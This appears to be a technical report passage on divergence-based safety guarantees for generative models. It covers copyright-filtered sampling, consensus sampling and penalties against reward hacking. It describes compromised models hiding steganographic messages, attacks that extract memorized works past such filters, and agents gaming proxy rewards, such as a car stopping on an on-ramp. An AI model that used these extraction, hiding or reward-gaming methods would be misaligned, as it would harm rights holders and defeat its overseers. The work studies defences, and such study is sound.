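Let V be the set of outputs substantially similar to C. The event bound gives p(V|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(V|x). If a model that never saw a passage would reproduce it with probability 2^(−300), then with k = 20 bits, p reproduces it with probability at most 2^(−280). A user can still obtain the passage by pasting it into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it, since the safe model would comply too. Vyas and colleagues regard this as reasonable and compare it to copying text into a word processor.

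Training a separate model without each work would be hopelessly expensive. Their solution is to split the training data into two halves, or shards, and train one model on each. If every protected work appears in only one shard, then one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, is safe for that work. (If a work may appear in up to m items, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one of them must lack it.) The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled:

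p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the sum of the minima, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models on that prompt. No output's probability under p exceeds its probability under either model by more than a factor of 1/Z(x), so the budget on prompt x is

k_x = log₂( 1/Z(x) ).

Suppose the two models each recite a different memorized poem half the time and otherwise behave identically. Taking the minimum of their probabilities removes both poems almost entirely, because each model gives the other's poem a probability of practically zero. The remaining outputs become twice as likely, so the budget is one bit. A similar algorithm takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities and limits KL instead of max-divergence, which gives a weaker bound on events, as the next section explains.

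Computing the rescaled minimum over whole texts or images is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a rejection-sampling method called CP-k. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data and compares that model's probability for the output with each safe model's. If the log-ratio is at most k for all of them, CP-k returns the output. Otherwise it draws again. Let ν be the share of draws that pass. Rescaling after the rejections adds log₂(1/ν) bits, or one bit if half the draws pass, so the final bound on the log-ratio is k + log₂(1/ν). Sampling takes about 1/ν attempts, and the total variation distance from the original model is at most 1 − ν.

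A smoother variant can still accept a draw that exceeds the threshold, but the probability of acceptance falls as the excess grows. When applied to q₁ with k = 0, this variant produces exactly the rescaled minimum.

### The reported experiments

To test CP-k on images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until the copies made up about 2% of the training data. A diffusion model trained on the full dataset reproduced both pictures. The log-ratios of its outputs fell into two separate groups, one containing only copies. CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

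Vyas and colleagues defend a factor of 2^500, which sounds absurdly large for a safety limit, by estimating that a model without access to a given picture would reproduce it pixel for pixel with a probability of about 2^(−7,680). Multiplying that by 2^500 still gives a bound below 2^(−7,000). This argument covers verbatim copies but not similar pictures. It also requires the event to be extremely rare under the baseline, which is plausible for a particular image but not for bad medical advice. The filter worked in the experiment because the ratios clearly separated the two groups, and the theorem contributed little to that result.

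For text, they trained pairs of language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on separate parts of a web corpus and combined each pair token by token. Combining the larger models lowered prediction loss slightly, from 3.2 to 3.16, perhaps because it averages out some of their errors. The average budget per token was 7% of the token's entropy (its average unpredictability) for the larger models and 13% for the smaller ones. If those averages held for each passage, the probability of reproducing a text would still shrink exponentially with its length. The researchers call this a crude interpretation, since the average is a poor guide for a passage that one model has memorized.

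### Verbatim copying under the definition

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) gives a proof of this weakness. He shows that a model built by the minimum rule can reproduce a protected work word for word from a prompt that contains none of the work's wording. (He is not the Cohen whose work on KL budgets appears above.)

The construction starts with an unusual but legitimate training procedure. It trains an ordinary model and also stores every training work in a lookup table, indexed by the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. If the prompt matches an entry, the model returns the stored work. If not, it answers as the ordinary model would. A prompt might ask for advice in rhyme about proceeding in life and facing fear and loneliness, and the stored work might be Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

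Suppose that book is in the first shard only and no other work has the same ideas. On this prompt, q₁ returns the book with probability 1. The second model was not trained on the book and answers with ordinary text, but it gives every possible text at least a minute probability, say 2^(−300) for the book. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is therefore 2^(−300) for the book and zero for every other output, because q₁ never produces anything else. Rescaling turns 2^(−300) into 1, so the combined model outputs the book every time.

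The event bound is still true here. Z is 2^(−300) and the budget on this prompt is 300 bits, so the bound on the probability of copying is 2^300 × 2^(−300) = 1. The safe baseline hasn't failed either, since q₂ would almost never write the book. The assumption that the two models overlap enough on every prompt to keep k_x small is false. The minimum rule computes whatever budget the prompt requires instead of enforcing a fixed one, and a prompt that triggers memorization in one shard can require all the bits in the work.

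Lookup tables are artificial, but large models also memorize, and there is evidence of the same effect in practice. Cohen discusses an attack that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi published in 2024 against a version of CP-k for image models. The protected model produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time when prompted with the target picture's original caption, and 8.52% of the time with specially written prompts. Repeating the request and keeping the closest match raised these rates to 13.64% and 77.36%, respectively. Their implementation fixed the share of accepted draws instead of the threshold k, so the theorem for CP-k does not strictly apply to it, but Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness.

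Enforcing a fixed k on every prompt would block the lookup-table trick, but Cohen proves that this is not sufficient either. In his second construction, the safe model ignores the prompt and returns random bits. The deployed model's bits are also nearly random, but each is slightly more likely to match the corresponding bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. A user can recover a bit by asking for it many times and taking the majority answer, and can reconstruct the entire dataset this way with a probability above 99%. The attack works because the limit applies to each answer separately, not to the user's whole series of questions.

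Cohen's own proposal applies the ratio limit to the training procedure instead of to each answer. If training is differentially private, removing one item from the data changes the distribution over trained models by at most a factor of e^ε (plus a small δ). Anything a user then does with the model, including a million queries, is further processing and cannot increase the ratio. The user must also be careful enough that the probability of copying a work would be at most β if the model had been trained without it. Cohen proves that the real probability of copying anything is then at most about e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of protected works the data gives access to.

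The guarantee requires that no protected expression occur in more than one training item. He thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data used to train a large general model. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the factor e^ε × N is about 30 million. Even if a user achieves a β of one in a billion, the lowest he conjectures to be possible, the bound on copying is about 3%.

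### Consensus sampling

When the safe baselines barely overlap, as on the lookup-table prompt, CP-k with a fixed threshold could keep rejecting samples forever. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) lets the system decline to answer instead. The method also doesn't require the developer to know which baselines are safe. It assumes only that some s of the developer's n models are safe, while the others may be compromised.

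Inspecting a model's output cannot catch every harm. For example, a compromised model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) in a way that provably no efficient test of the picture alone can detect. Comparing the models' probabilities still reveals it, because the compromised model assigns the picture a far higher probability than the other models do.

The algorithm repeats the following steps for up to R rounds:

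1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n.
4. Return y with a probability equal to this quotient. Otherwise start another round.

If no round succeeds, the system abstains. Suppose n = 3 and s = 2, two safe models share the bathroom baseline, and a third, compromised model always gives the dangerous answer.

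| Output | Each safe model | Compromised model | Chance of acceptance | Returned in a given round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.700 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.350 |
| Detailed | 0.299 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1495 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The algorithm draws the dangerous answer in a third of the rounds but almost always rejects it. The last column is simply the average of the two smallest probabilities in each row. In general, one round returns y with a probability g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. Whichever s models are safe, g(y) cannot exceed their average probability for y. Summing over a set U of unsafe outputs and over R rounds gives

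risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

Kalai and colleagues prove this for every set U, so again nobody has to define U. In this report's terms, every answer has a density ratio of at most R relative to an equal mixture of the safe models, so max-divergence from that mixture is at most ln R, if we ignore abstention.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs. A round fails with probability 1 − Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.5005, so with five rounds the system abstains 3.1% of the time and gives the dangerous answer 0.19% of the time, below the bound of 0.5%. Choosing one of the three models at random would give the dangerous answer 33% of the time. Of the answers the system gives, 0.2% are dangerous whatever R is, so a smaller R makes the system safer only by making it abstain more often.

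Kalai and colleagues show that the system's output has the same distribution as in a simpler procedure, in which the safe models alone write R candidate answers and the attacker influences only which one the system returns, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so a single response leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits of any secret.

They also claim that the algorithm is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no method can lower the worst-case risk without abstaining more often, or abstain less often without raising that risk. If a method multiplies the safe models' risk by at most ρ for every set of outputs, the same bound applies to single outputs, so the method returns each y with a probability of at most ρ × g(y). Summing over all y gives a probability of answering of at most ρZ. Consensus sampling reaches this maximum, with ρ equal to its probability of answering divided by Z.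 In the example, ρ is 1.94, well below the nominal R of 5.

### Tests, and the problem of overlap

Kalai and colleagues first tried the algorithm on strings of 64 random bits. One source was uniform, a second was slightly biased towards ones, and a third contained a hidden message of up to 16 bits. The algorithm suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones. A one-bit message appears by chance in half of all strings, so finding one was not unusual.

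The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from text. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that contained it. Consensus sampling never returned any of these images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23% with two, 10% with three and zero with four.

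These results agree with the theory but test it only weakly, and the researchers describe the experiment as a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the data are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The third assigned probability one to its own image and zero to every other, which makes Z about one half and the predicted abstention rates 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%.

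Independently trained language models would be a much harder case, because two good models can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose two safe models overlap by 0.9 on each token. Over a hundred tokens, their overlap can be as low as 0.9^100, about one in 38,000. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when most of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. If Z equals this minimum, a system with three models and s = 2 needs about 50,000 rounds to answer half the time, and the risk bound is then about 50,000 times the safe models' risk.

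Kalai and colleagues admit that low overlap is a crucial limitation and leave increasing it mostly to future work. They expect better results where answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. They also think the method suits planted backdoors better than jailbreaks, since one jailbreak prompt often works on many models, which leaves no safe group.

### Removing the abstention

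*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to always return an answer, in order to make it more useful. Its algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase". It takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest chance of acceptance and returns the one whose n − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum.

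The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is now the probability that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially with R. This is true if R is large compared with 1/Z. If the models hardly overlap, (1 − Z)^R stays close to 1 and the bound is hardly better than ρ, about which the theorem guarantees nothing.

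The effect also appears in the bathroom example, where the overlap is substantial. If all five rounds fail, each rejected output is the dangerous answer with probability two thirds. The trace phase returns the dangerous answer unless at least two of the rejected outputs were correct, because the compromised model gives that answer probability 1, and so the highest sum. The dangerous answer is returned in 46% of the cases that reach the trace phase. This raises the overall rate of dangerous answers from 0.19% to 1.6%, more than three times the original bound of 0.5%.

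The paper's experiments appear to show the opposite because they report a "safe rate", the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, which counts every abstention against a method. The safe models follow the output distributions of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful prompts, and the unsafe models are simulated perturbations of them. With a minority of unsafe models, the safe rate rises from 20.4% under consensus sampling to 82.9%, and abstention falls from 71.8% to zero. But the share of runs that end with an answer from an unsafe model also rises, from about 8% to 17%. When the unsafe models collude, it rises from about 16% to 32%.

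## The case for a limit in between: Rényi, chi-squared and a small allowance for exceptions

A limit on every density ratio applies even to outputs that almost never occur, so it can rule out harmless policies. Suppose a program sets the temperature of a greenhouse. The baseline's settings follow a bell curve around 20 °C with a standard deviation of one degree, and optimization shifts the curve up by one degree. The density ratio at temperature t is then e^(t − 20.5), which is 1.6 at 21 °C, 90 at 25 °C and about 13,000 at 30 °C. The ratio has no maximum, so the max-divergence is infinite, even though the optimized program picks a temperature above 30 °C less than once in a billion billion times.

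KL divergence has the opposite fault, because it can stay small when a rare event becomes much more likely. It is 0.5 nats for the greenhouse and also about 0.5 nats when an optimizer moves 0.05 of probability from the plain bathroom answer to a dangerous one with a baseline probability of one in a million. In the greenhouse, the probability of an equally rare event, a temperature above 24.75 °C, rises only to about 0.00009. Max-divergence ranks the two policies in the wrong order, because it is infinite for the greenhouse but only 10.8 nats for the other policy, which makes the dangerous answer 50,000 times as likely.

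The Rényi divergence of order 2 ranks them correctly. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres μ apart, Mironov (2017) derives D_α = αμ²/(2σ²) in *Rényi Differential Privacy*. At order 2, this is 1 nat for the greenhouse. The order-2 divergence for the dangerous answer is 7.8 nats.

### The event bound and its exponent

A Rényi limit of any order α above 1 gives an event bound. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which for non-negative numbers a and b reads

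Σ ab ≤ ( Σ a^α )^(1/α) × ( Σ b^(α/(α−1)) )^((α−1)/α).

For each output y in an event E, write Q(y) as the product of a = Q(y) P(y)^(−(α−1)/α) and b = P(y)^((α−1)/α). Summing over E gives

Q(E) ≤ ( Σ Q(y)^α P(y)^(1−α) )^(1/α) × P(E)^((α−1)/α).

The sum in the first bracket is part of the sum that defines the Rényi divergence, so it is at most e^((α−1)D), where D is the limit on D_α(Q‖P). Therefore

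Q(E) ≤ ( e^D × P(E) )^((α−1)/α).

As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches the max-divergence bound. As α falls towards 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

The table shows what the exponent costs when D is 1 nat.

| Baseline probability of the harm | Bound at α = 2 | Bound at α = 10 | Bound for max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 204 | 1 in 368 |
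| 1 in a million | 1 in 607 | 1 in 102,000 | 1 in 368,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 368 million |

A max-divergence limit lets the probability of any event grow by at most the same factor, here 2.7. Under a Rényi limit, the permitted factor is larger for rarer events. At order 2, the bound is proportional to the square root of the event's baseline probability. To guarantee that a harm stays below one in a million answers, a developer therefore needs a baseline that causes it less than once in 2.7 trillion. At order 10, once in 13 million is enough.

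In the original bathroom example, the probability of the dangerous answer rises from 0.1% to 5.2%. The order-2 divergence gives a bound of 6.4%, and the order-5 divergence gives 5.2%, almost exactly the true figure.

The bound holds at every order, so anyone who knows the divergence at several orders can use the one that gives the lowest bound. Mironov calls this a budget curve, as opposed to a single budget. In the greenhouse example, the divergence D at order α is α/2. For the one-in-a-million event, the best order is about 5.3, which gives a bound of 0.00012, not far above the true probability of 0.00009. Limits of the same order also add up over steps, which matters for long tasks.

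Higher orders are harder to measure, though. An estimate of D_α from samples averages the density ratio raised to the power α−1, and at high orders a few rare outputs account for most of that average. If the sample misses them, the estimate is too low. A developer who wants a firm limit at order 10 therefore faces a milder version of the problem with max-divergence, and may again have to build the policy in a way that guarantees the limit.

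### Max-divergence with exceptions

An (ε, δ) bound, Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ, deals with rare large ratios more directly by exempting a small amount of probability from the cap.

The exempted probability amounts to "exceptions" because any policy Q that meets the bound is within total variation distance δ of a policy whose max-divergence is at most ε. We can construct that policy by reducing every density ratio above e^ε to exactly e^ε and giving the removed probability to outputs whose ratios are still below the cap. The total probability removed is the hockey-stick divergence at M = e^ε, which is at most δ. In the bathroom example with a cap of 10, moving the excess to the plain answer gives probabilities of 0.392, 0.598 and 0.010. Sriraman and Block use a trimmed policy of this kind in their proofs about Best-of-N.

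A developer can use a sample to put an upper limit on δ. Sriraman and Block point out that the hockey-stick divergence never exceeds the "coverage", the probability that an output drawn from Q has a ratio of at least M. For the bathroom answers and M = 10, coverage is 0.052. To estimate coverage, the developer can draw answers from the optimized policy and count how many have a ratio of at least M. If none of 10,000 does, coverage is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

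The exceptions may include outputs that the baseline could never produce. A Rényi limit of order 1 or more forbids these altogether.

### From a Rényi limit to an (ε, δ) bound

Mironov proves that a limit of D on the Rényi divergence of order α implies an (ε, δ) bound for every δ between 0 and 1, with

ε = D + ln(1/δ)/(α−1).

Write x for e^D P(E), so that the event bound is Q(E) ≤ x^((α−1)/α). If the right-hand side is at most δ, there is nothing left to prove. If it is larger than δ, then x^(−1/α) is less than δ^(−1/(α−1)), and

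Q(E) ≤ x × x^(−1/α) ≤ x × δ^(−1/(α−1)) = e^ε P(E).

The proof bounds Q(E) by the larger of e^ε P(E) and δ, which is slightly stronger than the required bound, their sum.

With D = 1 and δ of one in a million, order 10 gives ε = 2.54, a factor of about 12.6. Order 2 gives ε = 14.8, a factor of 2.7 million, which is too large to be useful except for extremely rare harms.

*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) tightens Mironov's formula by working out which pairs of event probabilities a Rényi limit permits. In the example, this lowers the factor at order 10 from 12.6 to 8.8. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both formulas and a third by Asoodeh and colleagues, which *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) describes as optimal. Someone who knows the whole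 budget curve can tighten the result further. According to *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026), the best results also require the orders between 0 and 1, even for bell curves.

These refinements matter to privacy engineers, who often have to report a single pair (ε, δ). A developer interested in one harm gains nothing from Mironov's conversion, because it starts from the event bound and can only weaken it. In the greenhouse, with δ set to one in a million, the best order gives ε = 5.76. This limits the probability of the one-in-a-million event to about 0.0003, while the event bound limits it to 0.00012.

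### What a KL limit converts to

An output with probability δ under Q and a ratio of e^ε adds only δ × ε to the KL divergence. A KL limit therefore lets the optimizer use a very large ratio for a small share of outputs.

Sriraman and Block quote a general inequality that makes this precise. Many divergences have the form D_f = Σ P(y) f(Q(y)/P(y)), where f is a convex function that is zero and flat at 1. For all of them, the hockey-stick divergence at M is at most M × D_f / f(M). KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t ln t − t + 1, and with M = e^ε this gives

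δ ≤ D_KL / (ε − 1 + e^(−ε)).

Chi-squared divergence corresponds to f(t) = (t−1)², which gives

δ ≤ χ² × e^ε / (e^ε − 1)², or roughly χ² × e^(−ε).

So δ shrinks only like 1/ε under a KL limit but exponentially under a chi-squared limit. If each divergence is 0.5, a δ of 0.001 requires an ε of about 6.2 under the chi-squared limit and about 501 under the KL limit. A δ of one in a million requires an ε of about 13.1 under chi-squared and 500,001 under KL, and a factor of e^500,001 is too large to be a useful limit.

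The formula's limit declines slowly because the divergence itself can decline slowly. When the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises to 0.05, the hockey-stick divergence at M = 5,000 is still 0.045, compared with the formula's limit of 0.066.

Vyas and colleagues give a condition under which KL does yield a useful (ε, δ) bound: the logarithm of the density ratio must stay close to its average. Suppose the KL divergence is at most k bits, and that for outputs drawn from Q the base-2 log-ratio lies within a fraction τ of its mean, except with probability δ. Then for every event E,

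Q(E) ≤ 2^((1+τ)k) × P(E) + δ.

The proof splits E into the outputs with a log-ratio of at most (1+τ)k, which satisfy the multiplicative limit, and the rest, which together have probability at most δ.

The condition is plausible for long texts in which every token contributes a little. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens that contribute independently, with an average of 0.02 bits each and a standard deviation of 0.24 bits. The total then averages 20 bits with a standard deviation of 7.6, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 40 bits about 0.8% of the time. With τ = 1, the probability of any event E is at most 2^40 × P(E) + 0.008. If E is the reproduction of a passage with a baseline probability of 2^(−300), the first term is negligible and the bound is 0.8%. A larger τ lowers δ but raises the factor on P(E). At τ = 1.86, δ is about one in a million and the factor is 2^57. The first term is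 still negligible for this passage, but the bound would be useless for a harm that the baseline causes once in a million answers.

The condition fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose a model recites a memorized passage once in a thousand answers, with a log-ratio of 300 bits, and otherwise behaves like the baseline. Its KL divergence is about 0.3 bits. The log-ratio of the recitations is far above this average, so δ must be at least 0.001, the rate of recitation. The lemma is correct, but to apply it the developer must already know about the tail of the log-ratio, and a KL limit doesn't provide that knowledge.

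### Where the allowance can go

An (ε, δ) bound allows all of δ to go to the worst outcome, so for safety it can be badly wrong to read the bound as "max-divergence ε, apart from a negligible chance of failure". A policy that copies the baseline 99.9% of the time and otherwise recommends mixing bleach with ammonia satisfies the bound with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. If the baseline gives that advice once in a million answers, the new policy gives it about a thousand times as often.

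The bound is never less than δ, so δ has to be smaller than the rate of harm the developer wants to certify. With δ = 0.001, the bound cannot show that any harm occurs less than once in a thousand answers, however safe the baseline is. To certify a rate of one in a million by counting large ratios in a sample, a developer would need about three million answers, none of them with a large ratio.

An optimizer makes the allowance for exceptions more dangerous. In privacy, the exceptions are usually by-products of random noise, which isn't steered towards the most damaging disclosure. A reward maximizer uses any freedom it has in whatever way most increases its reward. With a cap of 10, an allowance of 0.05 and a reward model that overrates the dangerous bathroom answer, the highest-scoring policy gives that answer 6% of the time, and five of those six percentage points come from the allowance.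 Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found the same behaviour under a limit on total variation, which is the case ε = 0.

Mironov describes two ways the privacy guarantee can fail within the same δ. The protection may weaken gradually, with a somewhat larger ε half of the time it fails, an even larger one a quarter of the time, and so on. Or it may collapse completely and reveal the secret. The same (ε, δ) statement can describe both. The exceptions in the greenhouse example are temperatures slightly too warm for the cap, and those in the bathroom example are the poisonous advice.

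A Rényi limit separates the two cases. Suppose a harm has a baseline probability of one in a trillion. A limit of 1 nat at order 10 keeps its probability below about one in 25 billion. If that limit is converted to an (ε, δ) bound with δ of one in a million, the bound would allow the harm about once in a million answers. This is a good reason not to convert the Rényi limit.

Cryptographers faced a similar choice with lattice-based schemes, whose security rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. A security proof often describes an ideal scheme that draws numbers from an exact bell-shaped distribution, while the real program only approximates it. The traditional proof bounds the total variation distance between the two. This distance acts like δ, because it can add its full value to an attacker's chance of success, so it must be extremely small. In 2015 Shi Bai,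 Damien Stehlé and colleagues showed that Rényi divergence often allows a much rougher approximation. If a forgery succeeds with probability 2^(−128) in the ideal scheme and the divergence is small, its probability in the real program is at most about 2^(−64) at order 2 and 2^(−115) at order 10. The method suits attacks that should almost never succeed. It works less well when the attacker only has to guess which of two messages someone encrypted, because the ideal success rate is then one half and a multiplicative bound barely limits a small advantage over it.

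### Chi-squared divergence and reward hacking

The bounds so far concern the probability of harmful events. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to protect average quality when the reward is only a proxy. They call a proxy reward "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 in the situations the baseline encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline.

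One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but optimizing the proxy leads a self-driving car to stop permanently on the on-ramp, which keeps motorway traffic fast and strands everyone behind the car.

An agent of this kind acts over many steps, and its actions affect which situations it meets later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

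μ(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t × Pr( state s and action a at step t ).

A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward of each pair. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy's occupancy measure from the baseline's, and measure both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the baseline. The theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1−r²) χ²) ].

The proof resembles that of the event bound. If the proxy and the true reward are both scaled to have mean zero and variance one under the baseline, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with mean zero and variance 1−r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at α = 2, moving from the baseline to the new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1−r²) χ²).

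For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, so the deduction is 0.6. The proxy can then improve by at most one standard deviation, and a policy that achieves this improves the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the lower bound is −0.125 and the policy may be worse than the baseline. The right-hand side is zero for the baseline itself, so a policy that maximizes it has a lower bound of at least zero and cannot be reward hacking.

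Using the theorem requires a value for r, which is hard to obtain when nobody can measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which better policies exist but no policy raises the lower bound above zero. The guarantee also applies only to the average of the true reward. At χ² = 1, the order-2 event bound still allows a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 0.0014, and the average may still improve if the true reward counts that event as only moderately bad.

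### Why limits on single actions can fail

Language model training usually penalizes divergence between the trained model's and the baseline's action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for agents, no penalty based on the average of this divergence can guarantee an improvement, whichever f-divergence it uses.

In their counterexample, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one from which it never returns. Suppose the baseline leaves with probability 1% at each step and the optimized policy with probability 2%. The change in any one step is small, since the KL divergence is about 0.004 nats and no probability more than doubles. But the agent reaches the bad state sooner, and of the discounted time it spends in these two states, the share in the bad one rises from a half to about two thirds. Lowering the leaving probabilities and slowing the discounting together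 can make the divergence per step arbitrarily small while the harm stays about the same.

For chatbots, the two kinds of divergence are equal when the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. If each token counts as an action instead, the KL versions still agree up to a constant factor, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Agents that use tools or hold long conversations with people don't have this property.

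### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared with KL, and occupancy with actions, in five environments. The first was the traffic simulator. In the second, a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out political harm. In the third, the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetics and the proxy puts heavy weight on the price of insulin. In the fourth, they trained a small chatbot with a weak reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the true reward. In the fifth, a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but gets a high proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered even if they aren't.

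The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
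| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

The case for occupancy measures is the stronger of the two, and the insulin results support it best. The action-level penalties failed to improve on the baseline there, because slightly smaller doses at every step add up to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Both occupancy penalties cut the health risk by about a third. The advantage depends on what the occupancy measure includes. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared only states, not actions, chi-squared scored −2.18 in traffic, well behind the action-level penalties.

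The choice between chi-squared and KL made less difference, except in the tomato experiment. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on states alone. In the chatbot experiment, however, chi-squared beat the baseline at five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, whereas KL did so at only two neighbouring ones. The wider range matters because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot see. At the best strengths, the five chi-squared chatbots won between 52% and 54% of comparisons with the baseline, while one of the five KL chatbots won only 12%.

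The chatbot comparison has a flaw that favours chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote the KL penalty in the loss as ln r + 1/r − 1, where r here is the density ratio. Shah and colleagues showed that this expression, the K3 estimator, has the gradient of the reversed divergence. The chi-squared term is r + 1/r − 2, and its gradient does penalize large ratios. Part of the difference may therefore come from the direction of the divergence rather than its order.

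In the other four environments, the occupancy ratios cannot be computed exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used its output to estimate the log-ratio. The chi-squared penalty exponentiates this estimate, and the result was sometimes so large that training broke down. They clipped the penalty and, when estimating the divergence, trimmed the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Making the clipping range ten times wider or narrower had little effect on the results. But clipping and trimming both reduce the influence of the largest ratios, and chi-squared's protective effect comes from those ratios. A trained policy has the theorem's guarantee only if its true divergence is as small as the trimmed estimate.

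## How likely a rare harm can become under each limit

Like limits on max-divergence and on Rényi divergences of order above 1, a KL limit gives an upper bound on the probability of any event, but a much weaker one. Let H be the set of harmful outputs, with probability p under the baseline and q under the optimized policy. Merging all outputs into two categories, harm and no harm, cannot increase the KL divergence. If the budget is K, then

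q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ K.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It rises with q once q is above p, so the event bound is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. A computer can find it easily, but a simpler formula shows how it behaves. Expanding the logarithms turns the left-hand side into

q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, which is at most ln 2. The middle term is never negative. Dropping it and replacing h(q) with ln 2 gives

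q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The bound shrinks only logarithmically as the harm becomes rarer. If the baseline causes the harm once in a billion answers instead of once in a million, the bound falls by a third.

The exact bound is the best that K and p alone can give, because some policy attains it. This policy multiplies the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every other output by (1−q)/(1−p), with q chosen so that the left-hand side of the first inequality equals K. Since the density ratio is constant within each category, grouping the outputs into the two categories does not reduce the KL divergence, so the policy's KL divergence is also K.

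This policy is optimal under a KL penalty with weight β when a faulty reward model gives 1 to every harmful output and 0 to the rest. If the baseline harm rate is one in a million, the optimal policy causes harm in 21% of answers at β = 0.08 and in 99.8% at β = 0.05.

### The same budget under four limits

Suppose the baseline causes harm once in a million answers and the budget is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For all four limits below, the problem reduces to two outcomes, harm and no harm. Each resulting figure is attained by a policy with one density ratio for harmful answers and another for harmless ones. The last column gives the baseline harm rate needed to guarantee that harm stays below one in a million.

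| Limit | Highest probability of harm | Increase over baseline | Baseline rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 0.001% | 10 times | 1 in 10 million |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.003% | 32 times | 1 in 46 million |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.3% | 3,000 times | 1 in 9 trillion |
| KL | 20% | 203,000 times | about 1 in 10^1,000,000 |

KL permits so much because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. When 20.3% of answers are harmful, their ratio is 203,000, but its logarithm is only 12.2, so they add 0.203 × 12.2 = 2.48 nats. The harmless answers become about 20% less likely, which subtracts 0.18 nats, for a total of 2.30 nats.

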